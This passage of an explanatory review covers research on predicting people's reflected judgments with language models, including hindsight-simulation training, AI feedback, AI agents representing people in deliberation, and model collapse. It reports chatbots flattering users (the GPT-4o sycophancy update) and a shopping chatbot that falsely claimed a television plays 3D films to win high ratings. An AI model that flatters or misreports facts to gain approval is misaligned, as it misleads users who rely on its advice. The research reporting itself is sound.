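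Large changes of opinion were rare. The share of answers that moved by more than 1 point after the review ranged from almost none for GPT-4o to 8% for a small Llama model. The extra thinking also did not reliably make the models more moderate. Reconsidered answers were further from neutral than direct answers in five models and closer in the other five. GPT-4o's average distance from neutral rose from 0.45 to 0.62, while the larger Llama 3.3's fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

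Reconsidering also made nine of the ten models less consistent across runs. For the small Llama model, two runs of the same question differed by about 0.16 points on average when it answered directly and by about 0.36 after it reconsidered. Some of the apparent change in a model's answers is therefore chance, and researchers could estimate how much by asking again without telling the model to reconsider.

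The result also depends on how the researcher asks for an opinion. When Kour and colleagues asked the models outright which side of an issue they were on, their stated positions were often less progressive than their answers to the detailed questions implied. A researcher must therefore decide whether to use the stated position or the detailed answers as the model's "own view" before comparing it with a panel's.

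The study had no human participants, so these results are not evidence about how a person would change her mind. The models were also given no new information. They only reread their own text, whereas the rater who lowered her score from 8 to 3 had looked up the statute. When the models changed an answer, it was often because they should have been answering as an AI and not as a human, a reason no human rater would have.

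A model's revised answers would be useful if they predicted how people's views change after reflection better than a baseline that assumes no change. A developer who used those answers as labels for people's reflected judgments without checking this would be training the next model on the previous model's opinions.

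## Training on simulated hindsight judgments

Developers already train chatbots on labels made by language models. Most of these labels are closer to immediate judgments, since the model reads an answer and scores it. Researchers at Princeton University tried to produce labels more like reflected judgments. They simulated what happens after someone follows a chatbot's advice, then had a model rate the advice given the simulated outcome.

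### From labels to a chatbot

A preference label usually records a comparison. A rater reads two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores to the raters' choices using

probability that a rater prefers A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If seven raters in ten prefer A, its best-fitting score is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's.

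Developers then adjust the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If the training works perfectly,

new odds of giving A rather than B = old odds × e^(0.85/β).

Suppose the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training. With β = 1, it gives A 70% of the time after training, the same as the share of raters who chose A. With β = 0.1, the odds that it gives A rather than B are about 4,800 to 1. So even if three raters in ten notice that A is wrong, a chatbot trained on all ten labels may give A almost every time.

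### Answers that please at first

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

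*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The Decoder reports that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations where users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or suggested actions were rated below average, and some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. The same users did not rate the same advice twice, so the difference doesn't measure a change in anyone's judgment.

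Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception to this pattern, which makes sense because someone who never discovers a mistake has no reason to lower their rating.

### One television, two labels

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In one of their examples, a customer using a chatbot wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. She can see that A costs $1,807, B costs $1,475 and C costs $953. The chatbot also has a list of features, which shows that A and B play 3D films but doesn't specify whether C does.

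A chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that A, B and C all play 3D films and that C is the cheapest. A chatbot trained with hindsight replied that only A and B are listed as playing 3D films, and that B is the cheaper of the two.

The training labels come from a language model playing the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two stores, decides what to buy, and picks the store with the more satisfactory service. Suppose Store 1's chatbot gives the false reply and Store 2's gives the accurate one.

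- **Immediate feedback.** The customer would buy C from Store 1 or B from Store 2. Store 1 seems to save her $522, so she prefers its service, and the label rewards the false claim.
- **Hindsight feedback.** A simulation adds the outcome of each purchase. If C turns out not to play 3D films, she prefers Store 2, and the label rewards the accurate reply.

The hindsight label is a predicted reflected label. The reflection here consists of finding out whether the purchase has the feature she needed.

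With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item the customer bought meets her requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it gets all the information, including what the other items offered.

Partial hindsight failed in one case where a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that the $950 one was the only suitable option. She bought it and had no reason to complain, since it had the racks she wanted, but she had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the evaluator not seeing the other items.

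### Why a rough simulation might be enough

A customer's immediate rating depends on what she believes about the television, so the chatbot can increase it either by giving better advice or by raising her expectations. In hindsight simulation, a *world model* generates the outcome. This is a language model that predicts what happens next and doesn't need the conversation as input. Convincing the customer that television C plays 3D films then doesn't affect whether the simulated television plays them. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told her.

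They also prove that the evaluator doesn't have to see the entire future. Suppose each later step brings a benefit between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. If the evaluator sees N steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the total discounted value of the future is at most 10. The error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

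This proof assumes that the evaluator can accurately judge how things have gone so far, which a user who has adopted a false belief can't do. Removing the incentive to mislead also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. If the world model wrongly predicted that every cheap television plays 3D films, training would reward the chatbot for recommending C.

In the shop example, the chatbot has the relevant facts, and a bad reply misreports them. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives a tenant bad advice because its underlying model misreads a statute. The same model will probably repeat the mistake when it simulates the outcome, and repeated training on such labels could entrench it. Hindsight simulation should therefore be better at preventing deception than at correcting the model's ignorance.

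### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and also served as the world model. Each chatbot was trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 1,200 new scenarios. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which follows the procedure above with a separate reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model.

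The researchers measured *true utility* as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. For a suitable item, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Television B scores 1, and A scores 1,475/1,807 = 0.82. They also rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues report these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Training labels | Satisfaction (DPO) | True utility (DPO) | Satisfaction (PPO) | True utility (PPO) |
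|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet satisfaction was close to its maximum. Hindsight labels made the chatbots only modestly useful. If products were equally likely to have a feature, lack it or have it unspecified, about 30% of the scenarios would contain no suitable product, and a perfect chatbot would average about 0.70.

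Utility was only 0.05 or 0.06 higher with oracle hindsight than with partial hindsight. When Llama-2-7B was used as its own world model, its utility after PPO was still 0.12. So a fairly crude simulation was enough to help, at least on simple questions, such as whether a product has a listed feature.

The effects also carried over to other tasks. Training Llama-3-8B only on shopping with hindsight labels raised its average accuracy on four tests of false or unsupported claims from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 for immediate labels.

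### What the human study confirmed

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants chose questions from a short menu, saw the chatbots' pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

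| | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, participants rated the two chatbots about equally. After they learned the outcome, the average rating fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate labels and barely changed for the other. The chatbot trained on immediate labels made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, and the other made none.

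This is good evidence that training on simulated hindsight can produce a chatbot that serves real people better. But the participants only tested finished chatbots, and none of their ratings were used in training. Even the version the researchers describe as trained on human feedback had learned from a simulated customer. The participants also didn't spend their own money on a television or wait for it to arrive, and the median participant finished the study in under five minutes.

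The study also didn't test whether the simulated evaluator's hindsight ratings match those of real people. Liang and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which 30 people in each of ten scenarios talked to two stores' chatbots and chose their preferred store. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B in all ten scenarios, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. But the researchers don't report telling participants how their purchases turned out, so the comparison seems to cover only immediate preferences. Ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%, and a 16 to 14 majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

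Nobody seems to have compared a model's predictions of people's hindsight ratings with their actual ones, although the 200 participants have already supplied the actual ratings. Researchers could give Llama-3.1-70B each person's conversation, purchase and outcome, and ask it to predict their second rating. The baseline would assume that the second rating is the same as the first. *SimulatorArena* (2025) offers a possible template, since it compares the ratings that assistants receive with simulated users and with real ones, both for single conversations and for each assistant overall.

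The comparison matters more outside the shop, because training with simulated people doesn't always help real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on conversations with different simulated users, then tested them on 283 people. People preferred the assistant trained with a model prompted to play a person over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, about the same as chance. That rose to 58% when the simulated user had been fine-tuned on real people's messages.

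On an automated benchmark, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or coding. In the shopping experiment, a prompted model played the customer, but whether a television plays 3D films has a right answer. That may be why the training carried over to people, so there is less reason to expect the same for advice about whether to leave a job.

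*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses records of real conversations to train simulated users that also rate the assistant, and uses those ratings as the reward. The ratings are based on evidence about real users, but they still concern the conversation itself. To predict hindsight judgments in the same way, researchers would need records from people who came back after acting on the advice.

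### Labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels about harmfulness with labels from a model. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons and on human labels for helpfulness.

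This method replaces people's reflected judgments rather than predicting them, though the critique resembles reflection. People influence the labels by writing the principles, and the model decides how each principle applies. Under one principle, the model had to pick the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, which resembles a prediction but is about an imaginary person.

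Written principles have an advantage over thousands of separate labels because anyone can read them and object. Researchers could also test how the model applies a principle by comparing its choices with those of people who spend twenty minutes judging the same pairs by the same principle. The model's choices would then count as predictions of the judgments people reach after that kind of reflection.

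AI feedback has since become routine. Liang and colleagues cite research in which it worked about as well as human feedback. But a model that matches people's immediate labels also copies the faults in those labels. The shopping chatbot that made false claims had learned entirely from a model's immediate preferences. A chatbot can also learn to exploit the biases of the model that scores it, so Suh and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and on the benchmark. Anthropic still uses written principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, and Claude uses it to generate training examples and rank possible responses.

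### Imitating particular raters

PersonaJudge, by contrast, is designed to predict what one particular person will choose. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Raters could prefer either answer or stay neutral. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud.

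To predict a new choice, the researchers give a language model up to eight of the person's past choices, with or without the explanations. The model predicts whether the person will have a preference and, if so, which answer they will prefer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples was right 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% without examples.

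Some of the improvement is specific to the person being predicted. Across all the versions tested, predictions were more accurate with that person's examples than with other raters' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But PersonaJudge did not do significantly better than always predicting the person's most frequent label. When a rater disagreed with the majority, it predicted their exact choice about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three labels and 0% for always predicting the majority view.

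These predictions are of immediate judgments. Raters took just under a minute per choice on average, and He and colleagues scored the model against that original choice. The explanations took about five minutes each and improved the predictions, but raters gave them after choosing, so they may partly rationalise the choice. The researchers also didn't ask raters to repeat their judgments later, so the retest ceiling is unknown.

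The same procedure could produce labels that capture raters' judgments after reflection, with almost no extra work. After spending five minutes watching a replay and explaining a choice, a rater could choose again. Researchers could then test whether the model predicts the new choice better than the rater's original choice does.

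## AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

A predicted judgment can also affect a decision directly. Suppose a tenant can't attend her building committee's meeting about a rent increase, so she sends an AI agent. She has told it that she opposes the increase because the landlord never repairs anything, but at the meeting someone produces invoices for a year of repairs. The agent can keep opposing the increase, as she said she did, or give way based on a guess about what she would think after seeing the invoices. That guess is a prediction of her judgment after reflection, and it would affect the outcome before she knows the invoices exist.

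### How pluralistic agents work

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind at Google DeepMind. The researchers first had agents representing simulated people write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers then switched to a task with built-in conflict, in which a group divides a budget among four priorities in one area of AI policy. In the area of privacy, for example, the priorities included restricting government surveillance and paying people for the use of their data.

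The agent starts by interviewing the person it represents. It lists the priorities, asks how to divide the money, and then asks two follow-up questions, in which it may not ask for percentages. It then joins four other agents in a text chat with three rounds. In each round, every agent sends one short message and a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts a budget, and the draft from the third round is final.

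The agent may not say that the person it represents holds a view she hasn't expressed, or accept a proposal for her. It may change the position it argues for, particularly if someone disproves her reason for holding it, but it has to present the new position as something she might think. For example, the tenant's agent could tell the committee that she would probably accept the increase if the invoices are genuine.

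The researchers also gave each agent a random cooperativeness score from 1 to 10. An agent with a score of 1 concedes only to an objectively stronger argument, while one with a score of 10 readily compromises. How easily an agent gave way depended partly on this random score, regardless of how stubborn the person it represented was.

### What 746 people thought of them

In a preregistered experiment, 746 Americans each went through three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen topic for each. In one, an agent represented them. In another, they joined the chat themselves with four AI agents playing invented people. In the third, a single model interviewed them, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget.

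Most participants preferred to take part themselves. When they compared the processes at the end, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The calculation is

share of gap closed = (agents − single model) / (direct discussion − single model).

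The 68% matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The other two satisfaction measures give lower figures. In this table, the advantages are in standard deviations:

| Measure | Agents' advantage over single model | Direct discussion's advantage over single model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
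| Satisfaction questionnaire afterwards | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% (82% before rounding) |

On fairness, the difference between the agents and direct discussion wasn't statistically significant.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and differences in how accurate they found it explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Perhaps they missed taking part. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion", though others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when they did take part.

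Even in the "direct discussion", participants talked to four AIs. When the researchers asked them to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split, but nobody in the study had tried the discussion among humans.

The participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process, which involved a few minutes of interview or discussion. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion, so a baseline that predicted no change would have been off by the same amounts. Some of the change is probably noise, but no control group answered twice without going through a process.

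The experiment recorded people's judgments after reflection, but the researchers don't report whether the agents predicted them. They could ask each agent, at the end of its discussion, how its person will now divide the budget, and compare the answer with the person's actual division. An agent would need an average error below 13.9 points to beat the baseline.

### Longer messages and less compromise

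In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, and varied the instructions these people gave their agents. They measured an agent's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one its person wanted. They calculated similarity as 100 minus the total variation distance, the measure used in the Shin-Kori study. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the final budget is 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90, because 10% of the money would have to move for the budgets to match.

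Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferred percentages, and when they spoke later in the round. Instructing an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and Mistral-Large the least.

In a second run that used only Google's Gemini models, each extra 10 words per message brought the final budget 0.36 points closer to the person's own, and each step down in cooperativeness brought it 0.34 points closer. If those effects are linear and add up, someone who asks for 100-word messages and a cooperativeness of 1 gains about 6.5 points over someone who asks for 5-word messages and a cooperativeness of 10. Knowing how to instruct an agent could therefore matter about as much as having one, since people's budgets were only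 6.2 points closer to their own group's result than to the results of groups that had no agent for them.

Users would have a reason to choose these settings. In the human experiment, people with less cooperative agents viewed being represented more favourably relative to taking part themselves. But an agent that rarely concedes is a poor predictor of a person who would have changed her mind, and if everyone chose such an agent, the outcome could depend on which one held out longest. Organisers could fix the message length and rotate the speaking order, but deciding how stubborn each agent should be would be harder. One way is to show people a few counterarguments in the interview and see how they respond.

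### Earlier representatives

In *augmented democracy*, each citizen would have a software agent that expresses their preferences on many separate policies, so that they don't have to choose one party's whole programme. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tests how well language models predict these preferences, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state-owned companies.

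The researchers fine-tuned models on half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The models were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later version of the paper, Gudiño and colleagues report that the models tended to do better than assuming that everyone picks the proposals of the candidate on their own side of politics. The models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one.

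The models were more useful for estimating the whole group's preferences from a small sample. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding the models' predictions for some of the volunteers outside the sample raised that to about 75%.

All of these were immediate judgments. The volunteers picked between two proposals without briefing or discussion, and Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore deliberation. The models were given only a test volunteer's traits, so they were predicting what someone with those traits would choose.

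Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, came closer to predicting a judgment made during deliberation. They used records of 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five through an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models to write the criticism a particular person would make, given her original opinion and the draft.

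The *digital representative* didn't have to reproduce the person's words. It counted as good if the process led to a result worth as much to her as the one she would have got by taking part. When predicted criticisms from the fine-tuned models replaced the real ones, the estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all, but it fell significantly when the predictions came from models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

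However, another model estimated the agreement, and no participant read the revised statements made from predicted criticisms. A person might also agree equally with two statements that differ in content, such as one proposing a small wealth tax and one proposing a crackdown on tax avoidance. A representative that got her one policy instead of the other would still pass the test.

Participants wrote their criticisms after their opinions, but they were responding to a new text and never saw each other's opinions directly. A representative could often do well by repeating the person's first opinion. One participant, criticizing a draft on taxing wealth, agreed with some sort of tax but warned, "as I said earlier", that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger fine-tuned model generated a criticism that made the same point. To test whether representatives can predict reflected judgments,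 the researchers would have needed to ask people their position again at the end and check whether the representatives predicted the new positions of those who had changed their minds.

### Agents that rarely hear back

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents have taken part in 140 deliberations. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join new discussions without asking her. It writes an opinion for her and ranks proposed statements of the group's view. She can correct any of this later.

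Agents that joined on their own wrote more similar opinions than agents that had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions from agents that joined on their own opened with the same phrase about "technical safety governance". Having more information about the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the model's own tendencies may explain the similarity, although only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews.

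Users' corrections could show how often the agents were wrong, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. When a user revises an opinion, the revision doesn't show whether the agent misrepresented her or she has since changed her mind. In the first case the agent got her immediate judgment wrong, and in the second her judgment shifted in a way the agent might have predicted. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was.

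### The case for simulated deliberation

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, proposes a more modest role for AI. It argues that simulated discussions should "support rather than replace human judgment" by helping people deliberate.

Novice facilitators could practise by stepping into a simulated argument, seeing how the participants react, and trying again. Simulations could also give people something specific to criticise in an emergency, when there is no time to convene a panel. If a new virus appeared, a health official could simulate a debate about quarantine and travel in minutes, then send the transcript or a short summary to the affected communities and ask for their comments within 72 hours.

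The article also argues that officials shouldn't defer to a simulation's conclusion or use it to avoid engaging people on matters that affect them. In its view, simulated participants may add missing views to a low-stakes discussion, such as one in a classroom where everyone has a similar background, but they shouldn't replace efforts to recruit marginalised people. It says anyone who runs a simulation should disclose the model, the prompts and the number of runs. It also warns that people won't gain knowledge or political trust from a discussion they didn't take part in.

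The article also suggests that local governments short of money could run simulations in place of advisory citizens' panels, but this suggestion fits these limits less well. An official without a human panel would have little except the simulation to go on, and the simulated Shin-Kori panels favoured the opposite of what the real one recommended. The article leaves testing the accuracy of simulations to future research.

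### Whether an accurate forecast has authority

Suppose a future model makes none of these mistakes. It interviews every tenant in a city and correctly predicts what each would conclude about a rent law after a weekend of deliberation. The city then adopts the law that the majority would have supported. Many people would still object, even if they accepted that the predictions were correct.

They argue that a judgment gets some of its authority from people having made it, just as an election result gets its authority from people voting and not from a pollster's perfect prediction. A tenant who has deliberated can also explain her conclusion to a neighbour, who may point out something she missed. She can't answer for a conclusion that a model only predicted, because she hasn't done the thinking. If the law turns out badly, she and everyone else can fairly say that they never supported it.

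Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a related argument against automating the parts of democracy that are valuable for more than their results. Jarrett and colleagues also caution that they trained their representatives for simulation and don't propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

Someone who thinks procedures matter only for their results can reject this argument, because the law would be the same either way and the tenants would have their weekend free. But the city would need good evidence that the forecast was right, and the most direct way to get it is to have some tenants deliberate.

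Real deliberative polls face a similar objection, since most South Koreans neither sat on the Shin-Kori panel nor chose its members. But in that case, 471 people had actually considered the question and could explain their answers.

The best defense of these agents is that nobody consults most people at all. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, accept that predicting someone's preference falls far short of having a mandate to act for her. But they want agents for decisions where bringing people together would take too many resources, such as the everyday decisions of tenant committees and online communities. If the committee would otherwise never hear a tenant's objection, an agent that raises it gives her more of a say than she had.

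That argument is convincing as long as people would otherwise have no say. But a council that would have paid for a citizens' panel might decide that agents are good enough, and people would then lose the say the panel would have given them. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents in discussions that involve confidential information, where the people represented would find it hard to check what an agent had said for them or why it changed position.

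The reply is also a better reason to let an agent speak for someone than to let it decide for them. The tenant's agent can tell the committee about her complaint, and even that the invoices would probably satisfy her, without casting her vote. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the agents couldn't accept proposals, but the Policy Writer issued a final budget without asking anyone to approve it. A committee could instead send the tenant the invoices and her agent's predicted answer, and count the answer only if she confirms it. Since so few Habermolt users corrected their agents, the committee shouldn't treat her silence as agreement.

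## When a model is trained on its own predictions of reflected judgment

Suppose an agent predicts what a tenant would conclude about some invoices, and a committee accepts the prediction without asking her to confirm it. The committee then has no record of what she really thinks. If the agent's developer trains the next agent on thousands of these unconfirmed predictions, the new agent learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones, because nothing in the data shows where people would have concluded something else.

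Training a model on its own predictions can make those predictions self-confirming, and so can three other practices. A developer can test the model against answers written by another model and mistake agreement between the two for accuracy about people. She can define a "reflected judgment" as whatever the model outputs after thinking for longer, which makes that output correct by definition. Or she can ask real people to reflect with an AI's help, which produces genuine answers that may partly repeat what the AI told them.

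Using real people's answers would remove the circularity from the training data and the test. These answers help less if the people got their opinions from the model, and they don't help at all if the developer has defined the right answer as the model's answer. Some methods are circular in more than one way. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person writes every training label but relies on sub-answers from the model she is training. Hindsight simulation and Constitutional AI take most or all of the relevant labels from a model.

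### A toy version of the loop

The following simple model of repeated training is invented for illustration. A city wants to know what share of its tenants would support a rent law after a weekend of deliberation. I is the share who support it now, and H is the share who would actually support it after the weekend. M is the language model's own view, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

In each round, the developer collects a new batch of labels. A fraction s of them are real reflected labels, which average H. The model predicts the rest by starting from I and moving a fraction k of the way towards its own view. If k is 0, it predicts that nobody will change their mind, and if k is 1, it predicts that people who reflect will come to agree with it. The next model's view is the average of the whole batch:

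new M = sH + (1 − s)[I + k(M − I)].

Let I be 0.5 and H be 0.6, and suppose the model starts at 0.3, on the wrong side of both.

| Real labels (s) | Assumed move towards the model (k) | M after ten rounds | Where M settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | Wherever it started |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.479 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.527 | 0.536 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0, or 1 if it started above 0.5 |

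With no real labels and k = 1, a model keeps whatever view it starts with. A model that starts at 0.3 stays there, and so does one that starts at 0.9. If the developer also uses each model's own labels as its test set, both models will seem to make no errors.

If k is lowered to 0.8, even a model that starts at the correct 0.6 drifts to 0.58, 0.564 and eventually 0.5. The lower k removes the assumption that everyone will come to agree with the model, but the only information from people in this loop is their immediate judgment, so training gradually erases what the model had learned about reflection.

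If one label in ten is real and k is 1, M converges to 0.6, but the error shrinks by only 10% per round. After ten rounds, a model that started at 0.3 still predicts that the law would narrowly fail. If k is 0.8 instead, M settles at 0.536, between the real labels and the immediate judgments.

A k above 1 is possible because training can exaggerate what the labels contain. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a chatbot can end up giving an answer almost every time even though only seven in ten raters preferred it.

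The toy model also assumes that each batch is large enough that chance doesn't matter. Suppose there are no real labels, k is 1, and the batch has only 100 labels, each from a simulated tenant who says yes with probability M. When M is near 0.5, it typically changes by about 5 percentage points per round. If M reaches 0 or 1, it stays there, because every simulated tenant gives the same answer.

### What repeated training does to real models

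*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experimental test. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave a language model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or excessive agreement with users, then trained a new model on its output and repeated the process. In most of their experiments, each new model started from the same original model and learned about the trait only from its predecessor's text. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

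Amplification was rare. It happened in 12 of 270 runs when the models trained on free-form documents. When they trained on chat responses, superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples of it but faded almost to nothing in a run that began with 26. The growth did not recur in any of ten repeats that started from the same first model, with different random choices afterwards. With enough data, traits mostly stayed at the same level, in some runs for 20 cycles. In the toy model's terms, k seems to be close to 1 when data are plentiful and is often lower when they are scarce.

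Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, because a harmful trait probably won't keep growing by accident. It is less reassuring for someone predicting reflected judgments, because if a trait neither grows nor fades, a model that starts out wrong stays wrong, as in the first row of the table.

With preference training, by contrast, traits grew in many runs, sometimes to the maximum. The researchers used direct preference optimization to teach each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, and each cycle continued from the last model. The answers stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences got much shorter. When each cycle started from the original model instead, the growth almost disappeared. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and two families of open models, and they measured personality traits rather than predictions about people. Still, a developer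 who retrains on predicted labels can easily take the same precaution of starting from the original model each time.

A training loop can also run without labels. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a loop that rewards each answer with the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time. By the formula for reward training in the section on hindsight labels, with β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the probability of yes rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is useful if the model's most likely answer is the right one, as it may be in arithmetic. But if 60% of tenants would support the law after deliberation, the model starts out correct and is off by 36 points after three rounds.

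Differences of opinion can disappear even if the average stays correct. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses *model collapse* for the decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Collapse typically appears within a few rounds of training if each round includes too little fresh real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple case in which someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to the new data, and repeats the process. The spread shrinks to zero. Simulated people already differ too little from one another, and repeated training could reduce their differences further.

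Fresh real data help, though researchers disagree about how much. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a 2024 result in which collapse persisted even when some of the training data were real.

Preventing collapse also doesn't guarantee that the model settles on the right distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) explains that mixing in real data normally keeps a model from straying far from the real distribution, but that the loop no longer settles there if users choose which of the model's outputs go into the next round. Preference labels are choices of this kind, so a developer who adds some real data to a loop of predicted preferences should expect something like the 0.536 in the table.

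### Testing models against other models

A developer would notice a model drifting if she compared its predictions with people's judgments, but having another model score them is cheaper. Models used as judges may favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

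The researchers separated bias from quality by looking at cases where a judge chose between its own answer and an equally good one. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and the two models agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable because the researchers had deliberately picked close cases, but about one pair in five may still be in the wrong category. An error that the two scoring models share with the judge could also hide some of the judge's bias.

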